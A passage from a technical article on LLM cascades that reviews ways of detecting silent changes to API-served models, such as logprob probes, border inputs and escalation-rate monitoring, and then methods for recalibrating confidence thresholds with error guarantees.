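The rule made no mistakes in text retrieval, but its guarantee is weak there. The guarantee limits changed results as a share of all queries, including those the system rejects. With α at 10% and only 11.3% of queries accepted, it would still hold if 88% of the accepted results had changed. It also covers only whether a result differs from the one the original model would have returned, which may itself be irrelevant.

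Sending every rejected query to the original model would require running it for nearly 89% of text searches, so the rule suits classifiers better than retrievers. For retrieval, Zhou and colleagues give more bits to the layers whose rounding most changes the top document's lead over the second. At an average of 3.5 bits, 33.3% of top results changed, compared with 43.1% when they chose the layers by the usual measure of rounding error. The stored gap is a tuned threshold, so a developer who changes the embedding model or its precision has to measure it again.

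## How can a deployer detect that the scores have moved?

Deployers can look for a shift in the scores by sending test requests to the model, watching the scores on live traffic, comparing two versions on known examples, or paying people to check accepted answers. Only checking accepted answers measures the error rate directly, and it is usually the most expensive of the four methods.

### Sending the same request every hour

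Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a very cheap test. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens (5 to 20 of them, depending on the service). Rounding makes these vary a little from one request to the next, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages. If ā is a token's average logprob in one period and b̄ its average in a later one, the test statistic is

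S = (1/n) Σ |ā − b̄|

where the sum covers the n tokens seen in either period. When a token is missing from one response's list, they fill in the lowest logprob in that response.

A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. The test pools the responses from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes S. The p-value is the share of these splits in which S is at least as large as the observed value.

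Suppose a token's logprobs were −0.48, −0.50, −0.50 and −0.52 in four requests last week, and −0.58, −0.60, −0.60 and −0.62 in four today. With only this token, S is 0.10. There are 70 ways to divide the eight responses into two groups of four, and only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared their test with two others:

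| Test | AUROC for spotting altered models | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer written answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The logprob test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and changes the model much less.

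Most changes that small would not matter to a threshold, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to run a fuller test. The probe also can't detect changes to the deployer's own prompts or code, because it uses neither.

Chauvin and colleagues then ran the probe hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably harmless, because on a Chutes endpoint the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not.

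The count probably leaves out many smaller changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0, meaning the average token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the earlier two-label example, multiplying the margins by 1.5 raised one answer's score from 0.716 to 0.80. S for that answer is only 0.23, yet the same update increased accepted errors by half.

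The larger obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. A provider could also recognise the probe and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to the provider's reputation would make this unattractive.

### Probing a service that returns no logprobs

Without logprobs, a customer sees only the text. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely token, so a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the text the same. The exception is a prompt for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Rounding differences then determine which token the model picks, so the same request sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

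Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these prompts border inputs. They find border inputs by sending a service many one-token prompts, three times each, and keeping any prompt that produces more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear in three tries 75% of the time. They sample each border input 50 times as a reference. At every later check, they send five border inputs three times each and compare the token frequencies with the reference.

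Using five prompts prevents many false alarms. When a tie is still even, three samples all match 25% of the time, which looks like a broken tie. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

In tests on nine altered open models, border inputs detected changes with an AUROC of 0.90, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other method that works without logprobs reached 0.61 at the same cost. Monitoring 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days then revealed eight lasting changes.

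One of the eight had a public explanation, in Together AI's changelog. In January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which Chauvin describes as an entirely different model in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept applying a threshold tuned on the old model to one about twice its size.

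Border inputs are specific to a model, so the customer has to search for new ones after every change. The researchers found at least one on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched. The method fails when a service hides the start of the model's output, as two endpoints did by withholding the reasoning. It would probably also find few border inputs on a server with batch-invariant kernels, which remove much of the rounding variation. Customers of such a server could instead check that a fixed request still gives exactly the same answer.

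*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the search by using the same prompts for every model, though each check takes 800 short requests. The system converts the responses to vectors and tests whether their distribution has changed. When the researchers switched a model with 14 billion parameters from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, the next check detected it, as it did for a new model version and a change of serving software. In December 2025 the system raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

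A small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. That delay could matter if the server applies temperature before returning logprobs. With two options, a score of 0.766 at the old setting becomes 0.80 at the new one, so a deployer with a threshold of 0.80 would start accepting answers that used to be escalated. At one check an hour, the deployer would take about 18 hours to find out.

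### What 20 logprobs reveal about precision

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, show that a customer can sometimes work out the number format of a model's logits. The software computes each logprob by subtracting the same constant w from every logit:

logprob = logit − w

A low-precision format can represent only certain values. If the logits were in BF16, adding some constant w to all 20 logprobs will turn them back into numbers that BF16 can represent. In an example from *precision extraction*, adding 3.137399 to logprobs of −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806 gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, which are all BF16 values to within rounding.

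BF16 has 65,536 values, so the first logprob leaves at most 65,536 candidates for w, and the other 19 logprobs rule out the wrong ones. The search takes milliseconds. The chance that 20 BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit format by coincidence is about 2^−100.

Tested on 100 prompts per model, the method indicated that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used 32-bit logits, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16 logits. OpenAI and Google have not confirmed this.

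The method shows the precision of the logits, not of the weights, which limits its use for thresholds. A server can store weights in 4 bits and still compute logits in 16, so the result would look the same before and after the weights were quantized. The method also fails if the provider adds a little noise to the logprobs or returns only the chosen token's logprob. A deployer who suspects quantization would do better to track the logprobs themselves.

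### Watching the escalation rate

A cascade already records how many questions it escalates, so tracking the rate costs almost nothing. The difficulty is telling a real shift from chance. If a cascade normally escalates 20% of questions and receives 1,000 a day, the standard error of the daily rate is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The rate will therefore fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% on 95% of days even if nothing has changed. The number of questions needed to detect a change of δ is roughly

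n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 × 0.80 / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change.

| Change in the escalation rate | Questions needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,500 | 12.5 days |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 3 days |
| 5 points | 500 | 12 hours |
| 10 points | 125 | 3 hours |

These figures are optimistic because they depend on knowing the 20% baseline exactly and on the questions being independent. Estimating the baseline from recent traffic roughly doubles the number needed. Real users also send bursts of similar questions, and Monday's traffic may differ from Sunday's.

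Testing every day also makes false alarms more likely. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect for judges. A common test, rerun on a rolling window with every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each observation. That factor averages 1 if nothing has changed and tends to be larger if something has. Without a change, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, no matter how often the deployer checks it. A version that followed several scores at once raised false alarms on 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

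Companies also use simpler rules. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Target in which a judge scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 and flags the worst for human review. Every four hours, the system compares the share flagged with the past week's average. A rise of 15 percentage points triggers a warning, and 25 triggers a critical alert. To catch slow drift, the system also compares the past week with the past month and warns at a rise of 10 points.

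Those limits would be too loose for many cascades. In the earlier worked example, the update that added 242 accepted errors moved the escalation rate by only 10 points, from 30% to 20%. Target's limits on the flagged share also apply only to rises, so they would not catch a fall like this one. A separate rule does raise an alert if the average score jumps by 2 points, on the grounds that a sudden improvement is more likely to be a data problem. A confidence gate needs alarms for both rises and falls in the escalation rate, because a fall may mean that more errors are being accepted.

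The full distribution of scores can reveal changes that don't affect the escalation rate. If an update gave every accepted answer a score of exactly 0.95, the escalation rate at a threshold of 0.80 would stay the same. A chart of the scores would show the change immediately, and the share of answers with the most common score would rise.

### Was it the model or the questions?

A deployer can't tell why the escalation rate changed from the overall rate alone, even if it is measured precisely. Suppose three quarters of questions are easy and 10% of those are escalated, while the rest are hard and 50% of those are escalated. The overall rate is 20%. It rises to 25% if the share of hard questions grows to 37.5%. It also rises to 25% if the mix stays the same but a model update raises the two rates to 12.5% and 62.5%. The deployer needs to investigate the model only in the second case, but can't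 distinguish it from the first using the overall rate.

To tell whether the system or the users' questions have changed, the deployer can save a few hundred typical questions and regularly send them through the live system, with its current prompt and code. Because these questions stay the same, a change in their escalation rate beyond the usual noise means that something in the system has changed. This check also catches missing logprobs that the program has replaced with a default score.

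Repeating the same questions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that 25 of 500 questions go from accepted to escalated and 5 go from escalated to accepted, so the escalation rate rises by 4 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. With 500 fresh questions from live traffic, the same 4-point rise would occur by chance about 1 time in 40.

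*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends counting every changed decision on such a set:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the system's decision on question x, such as answering or escalating. In the example, D is 30/500, or 6%, although the escalation rate moved by only 4 points. If 15 questions had moved in each direction, the escalation rate would not have changed, but D would still be 6%. *RADE* notes that this measure can't detect a changed answer if the decision stays the same. For example, a question that the gate accepted both times counts as unchanged even if the answer went from right to wrong.

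Li tested whether rescoring a fixed set of items could distinguish a change in the judge from a decline in the product. The set held 200 items that people had already scored, and the current judge rescored one after every five live items. Only a change in the judge could alter its scores on these items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 live items. With 50 fixed items rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

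The monitor never attributed that switch to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new judge was more lenient and Li's product monitor checked only for falling scores, so it could hardly have raised an alarm. Li's other test was harder because a stricter scoring prompt lowered most of the scores, as a worse product would. The method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. In the other ten, the alarm on the live scores came too long before the alarm on the fixed items.

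A fixed test set goes out of date as users' questions change, so it can't replace live monitoring. Nesen and colleagues recommend both, because live monitoring can reveal problems that appear between runs of the fixed set.

### Auditing a new version before the switch

A deployer who knows that an update is coming can compare the old and new versions in advance. Zhang and Yang, whose model of score changes appeared earlier, propose an audit for judges that takes about 200 calls. Both versions score a set of anchors, examples whose quality is already known. The deployer then asks three questions in this order:

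| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the scores share one value, or the clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Do not deploy |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a repeat run | Rescore the items or keep the old version |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of the anchors change sides at the cut-off | Recalibrate |

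Recalibration comes last because it can correct only an origin change. Zhang and Yang measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing most of their data on open models, so they tested the cut-offs on two later pairs of API models, with 288 calls for each pair. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the gap between clean and flawed anchors narrowed from 3.52 to 3.11 SD, far above the 0.30 limit, and 12.5% of the anchors changed sides. From DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model, the gap widened from 1.78 to 2.12 SD, and 16.7% changed sides. The audit recommended recalibration both times, and Zhang and Yang count both as correct diagnoses.

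However, those tests did not check whether the order of the items had changed. For the GPT pair, τ was 0.85 between the versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when each version repeated its own scoring. Under the published rule, the deployer should have rescored the items or kept GPT-5.4. All three pairs of open models also fail the order check. The rule probably needs to tolerate some reordering, or it may almost never lead to recalibration.

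A larger test supports this mixed diagnosis. Among 220 other proposals, recalibrating on the anchors reduced the share that changed sides between the GPT versions from 33% to 19%, but more than half of the disagreements remained.

The anchor test had also greatly understated the problem. With 48 anchors, 12.5% is six items, and two fewer would have put the result below the 10% limit. Zhang and Yang advise a larger check whenever a result is close to a limit. They found that about 24 anchors were enough when a judge was working well, as long as the set included both clean and flawed examples. Of the sets of eight anchors they picked at random, 62% could not be used to measure the gap.

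The share of scores that fell on a single value was a more reliable sign of collapse than the gap. The gap for Mistral's collapsed judge was 0.24 SD, so close to the limit that only about half of the resampled anchor sets triggered the warning. That judge still worked on code reviews, so the anchors need to come from the deployer's own task.

To adapt the audit to a confidence gate, a deployer can use questions with known answers as the anchors and measure the gap in confidence between the model's right and wrong answers. Each version must generate its own answers, because an update changes the answers as well as the scores. The audit's limit on how many answers can share a score may also be too strict for stated confidence. Three of the six models that Dai and Wang tested gave more than half of their answers the same score, so they would fail the audit before any update. For these models,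 it makes more sense to check whether that share has grown.

### Checking the answers the gate accepted

To measure the error rate directly, someone has to take a random sample of accepted answers and find out whether each is right.

*MOSS* contains a clear case of the escalation rate improving while errors rose. Nesen and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt, partly to reduce the number of alerts, and tested both prompts on about 420 recommendations that people had labelled. Seventy-seven of these were poor. With either prompt, the system flagged recommendations that scored 3 or less and let the others through. The counts below follow from the published rates:

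| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for review | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| Poor recommendations caught | 58 | 45 |
| Poor recommendations let through | 19 | 32 |
| Share of unflagged recommendations that were poor | 5.9% | 9.6% |

With the new prompt, the judge flagged fewer of the same recommendations and missed more of the poor ones. Someone watching only the share flagged might have concluded that the recommendations were getting better. Nesen and colleagues knew about the additional misses from the labels but deployed the new prompt anyway, because it gave reviewers a manageable number of alerts and produced fewer formatting errors.

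Labelling enough answers to detect a change can take a long time. In the earlier worked example, an update raised the error rate among accepted answers from 6.8% to 9.0%. A deployer would need about 1,100 labelled answers to detect that increase by the same standards used for the escalation rate. Labelling them would take about 37 hours at two minutes each.

Sampling mostly from answers just above the threshold can reduce the number of labels needed. In that example, the 1,000 newly accepted answers all had new scores between 0.80 and 0.889, and 24% of them were wrong. Before the update, about 16% of answers in that range would have been wrong if the scores were calibrated and evenly spread. Detecting that difference takes only about 150 labels. The deployer should still check some answers with higher scores, because an update can also lead the model to give wrong answers high scores. The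 reasoning prompt that doubled Qwen's error rate seems to have done this.

If the deployer samples some score ranges more heavily than others, the overall error rate has to be an average weighted by each range's share of accepted answers. Suppose the 150 labels show a 24% error rate in the lower range, which holds 1,000 of the 8,000 accepted answers, and a separate sample shows 7% in the rest. The overall rate is (1,000 × 0.24 + 7,000 × 0.07) / 8,000, or about 9%. Pooling the labels would overstate this rate because the lower range is oversampled.

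Another model can do some of the labelling. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many from a second model. In its question-answering test, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds on the error rate.

The human labels correct for the second model's mistakes. Suppose the second model checks 5,000 accepted answers and judges 6% of them wrong. People then check 400 of those answers and find 8% wrong, while the model had judged 5% of the same 400 wrong. The corrected estimate is 6% plus the 3-point difference, or 9%. The fewer mistakes the second model makes, the less this estimate varies from sample to sample.

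In a cascade, the strong model that already answers the escalated questions is the obvious choice to grade the cheap model's answers. But it may share some of the cheap model's mistakes, especially if the cheap model was distilled from it, and so mark wrong answers as right. Its vendor can also update it without notice, so the deployer needs fresh human labels to keep the correction for its grading errors accurate.

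## How is a threshold recalibrated after a change?

A deployer recalibrates a threshold by refitting it to scores from the changed system. The method depends mainly on how many labelled answers the deployer has. With none, the deployer can still hold the cost steady. A few dozen labelled answers for each kind of question are often enough to correct the scores, and a few hundred can support a limit on the error rate.

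### Keeping the escalation rate constant

Quantile matching needs no labels. The deployer runs the new model on recent questions and sets the threshold so that the gate escalates the same share as before. In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 0.80 escalated 30% of questions. After the update that multiplied every margin by 1.5, 30% of the new scores are below 0.889, so 0.889 becomes the new threshold. With a sample of 1,000 questions, the escalation rate will usually be within 3 percentage points of the target.

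Tied scores can make an exact match impossible. In the earlier example of stated confidence, no threshold gave an escalation rate between 26% and 62%. To reach 30%, the gate could escalate every answer scored below 90 and a random one in nine of those scored exactly 90.

A deployer can also convert the scores to percentiles and keep the threshold fixed. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) does this for a forecasting model that is retrained on a longer history each period. It replaces each score with the share of the model's own recent validation scores that are at or below it. A percentile of 0.90 then has the same meaning after every retraining, although the corresponding raw score may differ.

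Quantile matching preserves a cascade's cost but not its accuracy. The gate in the first section escalated 10.5% of questions, and 4.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Suppose an update lowers the cheap model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and the deployer resets the threshold to keep the old escalation rate. Of every 100 questions, the model now gets 20 wrong, but the gate escalates only 10.5. Even if the scores ranked every wrong answer below every right one, the gate would still accept 9.5 wrong answers, which is 10.6% of all the answers it accepts. If accuracy rose to 96% instead, at least 6.5 of the 10.5 escalations would be unnecessary.

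The match also holds only for questions like those in the sample. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that restarts a conversation when the model's average token entropy jumps from one turn to the next. They set the jump size that triggers a restart separately for each model, using about 80 GSM8K examples. The 90th percentile of the jumps was 0.1 for Phi-4, 0.2 for GPT-4.1 and 0.3 for GPT-4o, so no single threshold would have suited all three.

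A 90th-percentile threshold should trigger a restart on about one turn in ten, but across the study's five tasks it did so on one turn in seven with Phi-4 and one in 38 with GPT-4.1. Khalid and colleagues see this as a strength, because Phi-4 struggled more on the other tasks and so needed more restarts. But a deployer therefore can't use one task's questions to predict how often restarts will happen on others. For the same reason, quantile matching should target the old model's escalation rate on the same sample, not its average over the previous month.

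### Giving scores a fixed false-positive meaning

Banks that sort borrowers into rating grades also have to decide what to hold constant. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* says a bank can fix either the default rate in each grade or the distribution of good borrowers across the grades. Either way, the bank has to update the score limits between grades periodically.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes something close to the second approach at Cisco, for models that detect attacks. Security teams retrain these models often because attacks change quickly, and each retraining shifts the scores. Harmless traffic changes more slowly, so Berlin ties the scores to the false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that a threshold would flag.

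For each release, the developer scores a large set of known-harmless examples and sorts the results. With 10,000 examples, the 100th highest score is roughly the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The developer then maps the raw scores onto a fixed scale on which 0.3 means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. A customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can keep that setting across releases, even though the corresponding raw score changes.

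The number of harmless examples needed follows from the sampling error. If the true rate is p and the developer has n examples, the 95% margin of error is about 2√(p/n) when p is small. For the margin to be at most a fraction r of the rate, we need

2√(p/n) = rp, which gives n = 4 / (r²p)

Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value (0.75% to 1.25%) takes 4 / (0.0625 × 0.01) = 6,400 examples. Estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative accuracy takes 64,000.

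Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, fitting the scale on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on another 139,315. At targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the actual rates were 10.05%, 1.02% and 0.10%. At 0.01%, the actual rate was 0.0093%, but this was based on only 13 transactions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin also reports that 24 legitimate transactions in the fitting data shared the top score, which would rule out any rate between zero and 0.04% and is hard to reconcile with a working threshold at 0.01%. The scale worked on fresh transactions, but the test used one detector and one split of the data, so it did not cover retraining.

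In a cascade, the harmless examples would be right answers, and a false positive would be a right answer that the gate escalates. To hold the false positive rate at 5%, plus or minus 1.25 percentage points, a deployer would need about 1,280 answers known to be right. These are harder to collect than harmless network traffic, because someone has to check each answer. The method also doesn't keep the share of errors that the gate catches constant. As Berlin points out, a detector that had stopped catching attacks would still fit the scale, so developers have to compare detection rates separately.

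### Correcting the scores with labels

A deployer whose labelled answers include both right and wrong ones can fit a map from raw scores to the probability that an answer is right. The simplest map is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, T. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The best T minimizes the average log loss, which is lower when the options labelled correct get higher probabilities.

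Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the deployer has labelled 50 of its answers, ten at each of five scores. The model's average score is 0.84, but only 35 of the 50 answers (70%) are right. The average loss is lowest at about T = 1.84, where it is 0.577, compared with 0.633 at T = 1 and 0.592 at T = 3. A raw score of 0.90 has a margin of 2.197, so its corrected score is sigmoid(2.197 / 1.84), or 0.77.

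| Raw score | Right answers out of 10 | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Isotonic regression, used in the last column, starts from the observed accuracy at each score and changes it only where a higher score has a lower accuracy. Accuracy falls from 70% at 0.80 to 60% at 0.85, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and assigns both scores the combined accuracy of 65% (13 out of 20). The method can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more labels than temperature scaling and creates ties between scores.

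For a gate with a single threshold, correcting the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold, but corrected scores also let the deployer set the threshold from costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as an escalation, and the strong model is always right, the gate should escalate whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. The threshold on the corrected scores is therefore 0.90, whichever model produced them.

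Kotte used isotonic regression to correct the photo-search cascade's raw scores, which were based on the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. This gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for temperature scaling on the same calibration set. The table compares the cascade's cost with that of other methods at the same target accuracy, as a multiple of the cost of running the small model on everything.

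| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Isotonic regression, then a threshold | 2.08 |
| Conformal threshold on the raw score | 2.18 |
| Tuned confidence threshold | 2.24 |
| Threshold on token entropy | 2.31 |
| Large model only | 3.02 |

Kotte's comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that calibration deserves more engineering effort than threshold tuning. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so a threshold on the raw score, tuned to the same target, would have made the same decisions except where the regression created ties. The conformal method used the same raw score, so its extra cost must come mainly from how it chose the threshold. The entropy method used a different score.

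### How far an old correction carries over

A single correction can make scores worse if different kinds of question need opposite changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Laya's expected calibration error (ECE) looked acceptable at 0.073 on 1,065 synthetic questions, but it was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Correcting all the scores with one temperature raised ECE to 0.173.

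Khan and Misri then fitted a separate temperature for each group of questions, which roughly halved the average calibration error across the groups. They also chose thresholds that aimed for an error rate of 10%:

| Gate | Questions answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, corrected scores | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| One threshold per group, original scores | 45.4% | 10.3% |

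The last two rows are nearly the same, so the improvement came from separating the groups, and the correction added little. A deployer could therefore leave the scores uncorrected and store a separate threshold for each kind of question.

Temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error by more than a third with only 10 labelled questions per group, while isotonic regression needed 80. A language model wrote the questions and the labels, so recalibrating on real traffic may take more labels.

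Khan and Misri tested how well an old correction works after a change by fitting one on ordinary text and applying it to altered versions of the same questions. The worst alteration was putting everything in capitals, which cut accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the average calibration error to 0.260. The old correction reduced that error to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, so the old correction gave 63% of the improvement that refitting did. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the figure was only 38%.

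Corrections carried over less well between models. For questions with three to five options, the original Laya needed a temperature of 0.75, which raises confidence, but thirty retrained versions needed temperatures between 1.03 and 2.08, which lower it. Applying the original's correction to any of them would have moved the scores in the wrong direction. Khan and Misri advise refitting the temperature for every version that controls a gate.

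Refitting may not help either. It reduced the calibration error for 31 of 33 versions when the fitting and test questions came from the same random mix, but for only 21 when the test questions came from a question set left out of the fitting. So the labelled examples should come from the deployer's own recent traffic.

### Putting a limit on errors

A threshold that meets an error target on the calibration set may miss it on live questions, because the deployer chose it partly for its luck on that set. The Clopper–Pearson limit allows for this. Suppose a threshold accepts n calibration answers, of which k are wrong. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be

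Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true error rate were any higher, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time.

When there are no errors, the sum is just (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, we need 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, so the threshold must accept at least 29 answers without a mistake. Each error raises the number required:

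| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed | Highest observed error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0% |
| 1 | 46 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 61 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 103 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 167 | 6.0% |

The deployer tests each candidate threshold this way and keeps the lowest one that passes. If none passes, the gate escalates everything. With few labels, the observed error rate has to be far below 10% to pass, so the gate accepts fewer answers than it safely could.

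Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, measured how much this caution reduces use of a cheap model. Their router uses only the question to choose between Mixtral-8x7B, the cheap model, and GPT-4. They counted a failure when Mixtral was wrong and GPT-4 would have been right. On school mathematics, they aimed for a failure rate of at most 30% with 90% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson threshold sent 36.7% of questions to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those failed. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way sent it 59.6% of questions but missed the target, with 31.7% failing. These figures come from a single split of the data, so chance could explain a miss that small. On MMLU, both thresholds met a 20% target, and the cautious one reduced Mixtral's share of questions by only about 2 percentage points.

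The 95% confidence can also be overstated. Salem and colleagues used this rule in their tests of prompts and precision, and the error rate exceeded 10% in about a tenth of trials instead of a twentieth. A likely cause is that they tested 100 candidate thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed, which raised the chance of accepting an unsafe threshold. Random variation in the test questions probably added to the count. They instead blame the small calibration set, which they say makes the limit loose, but a loose limit is cautious and should lead to fewer violations.

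Uddin and Bauer mention a stricter procedure that avoids the problem. The deployer starts with a high threshold, lowers it one step at a time and stops at the first failed test. The starting threshold has to accept at least 29 calibration answers, or the first test will fail automatically.

### What a model change does to the guarantee

The limit depends on exchangeability, the assumption that if the calibration and live examples were shuffled together, their order would not show which were which. A model change breaks this assumption because the calibration scores and errors came from the old model and the live ones come from the new model. The 95% confidence therefore applies only to the old model.

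The deployer can restore the guarantee by running the labelled calibration questions through the new model and choosing the threshold again. If the questions have fixed reference answers, as in multiple choice, a program can grade the new answers, so reusing the old calibration set takes very little work. Open-ended answers need new labels because the new model has written different text.

Salem and colleagues measured how the share of questions answered grows with the number of labels. They kept the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and changed the question set from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge.

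| New labelled questions | Answered, new labels only | Answered, old and new labels combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

A threshold needs at least 29 labels to pass, so 25 are too few even if every answer is right. Most of the benefit of adding labels comes by 250. Including the old examples helped at first but hurt performance once there were 100 new ones. Combining old and new examples also gives up the guarantee, because the old questions are not exchangeable with the live ones. This table is only a rough guide, since the numbers after a model update will depend on the new model's accuracy and on how well its scores rank answers.

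Label errors also shift the threshold. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Most answers were right, so most flips marked a correct answer as wrong and made the threshold stricter. Labels from a strong model that shares the cheap model's mistakes would instead make the threshold too permissive.

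### Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

Another approach is to adjust the setting a little after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for systems that return a set of candidate answers, or a range of values, that should usually include the truth. If α is the target miss rate, the system uses its own working level αₜ at step t and updates it by

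αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it did not. A lower αₜ makes the next set larger and so more cautious. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so αₜ settles only when about one set in ten misses.

The method needs no assumption about how the data change. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

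(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 outcomes. The average can also be close to the target despite a bad period after an update, if a later cautious period offsets it.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock market volatility, aiming for 90% coverage. Its coverage stayed close to 90% over rolling two-year windows, while the fixed method's coverage strayed far from that target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the four stocks in the main comparison because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

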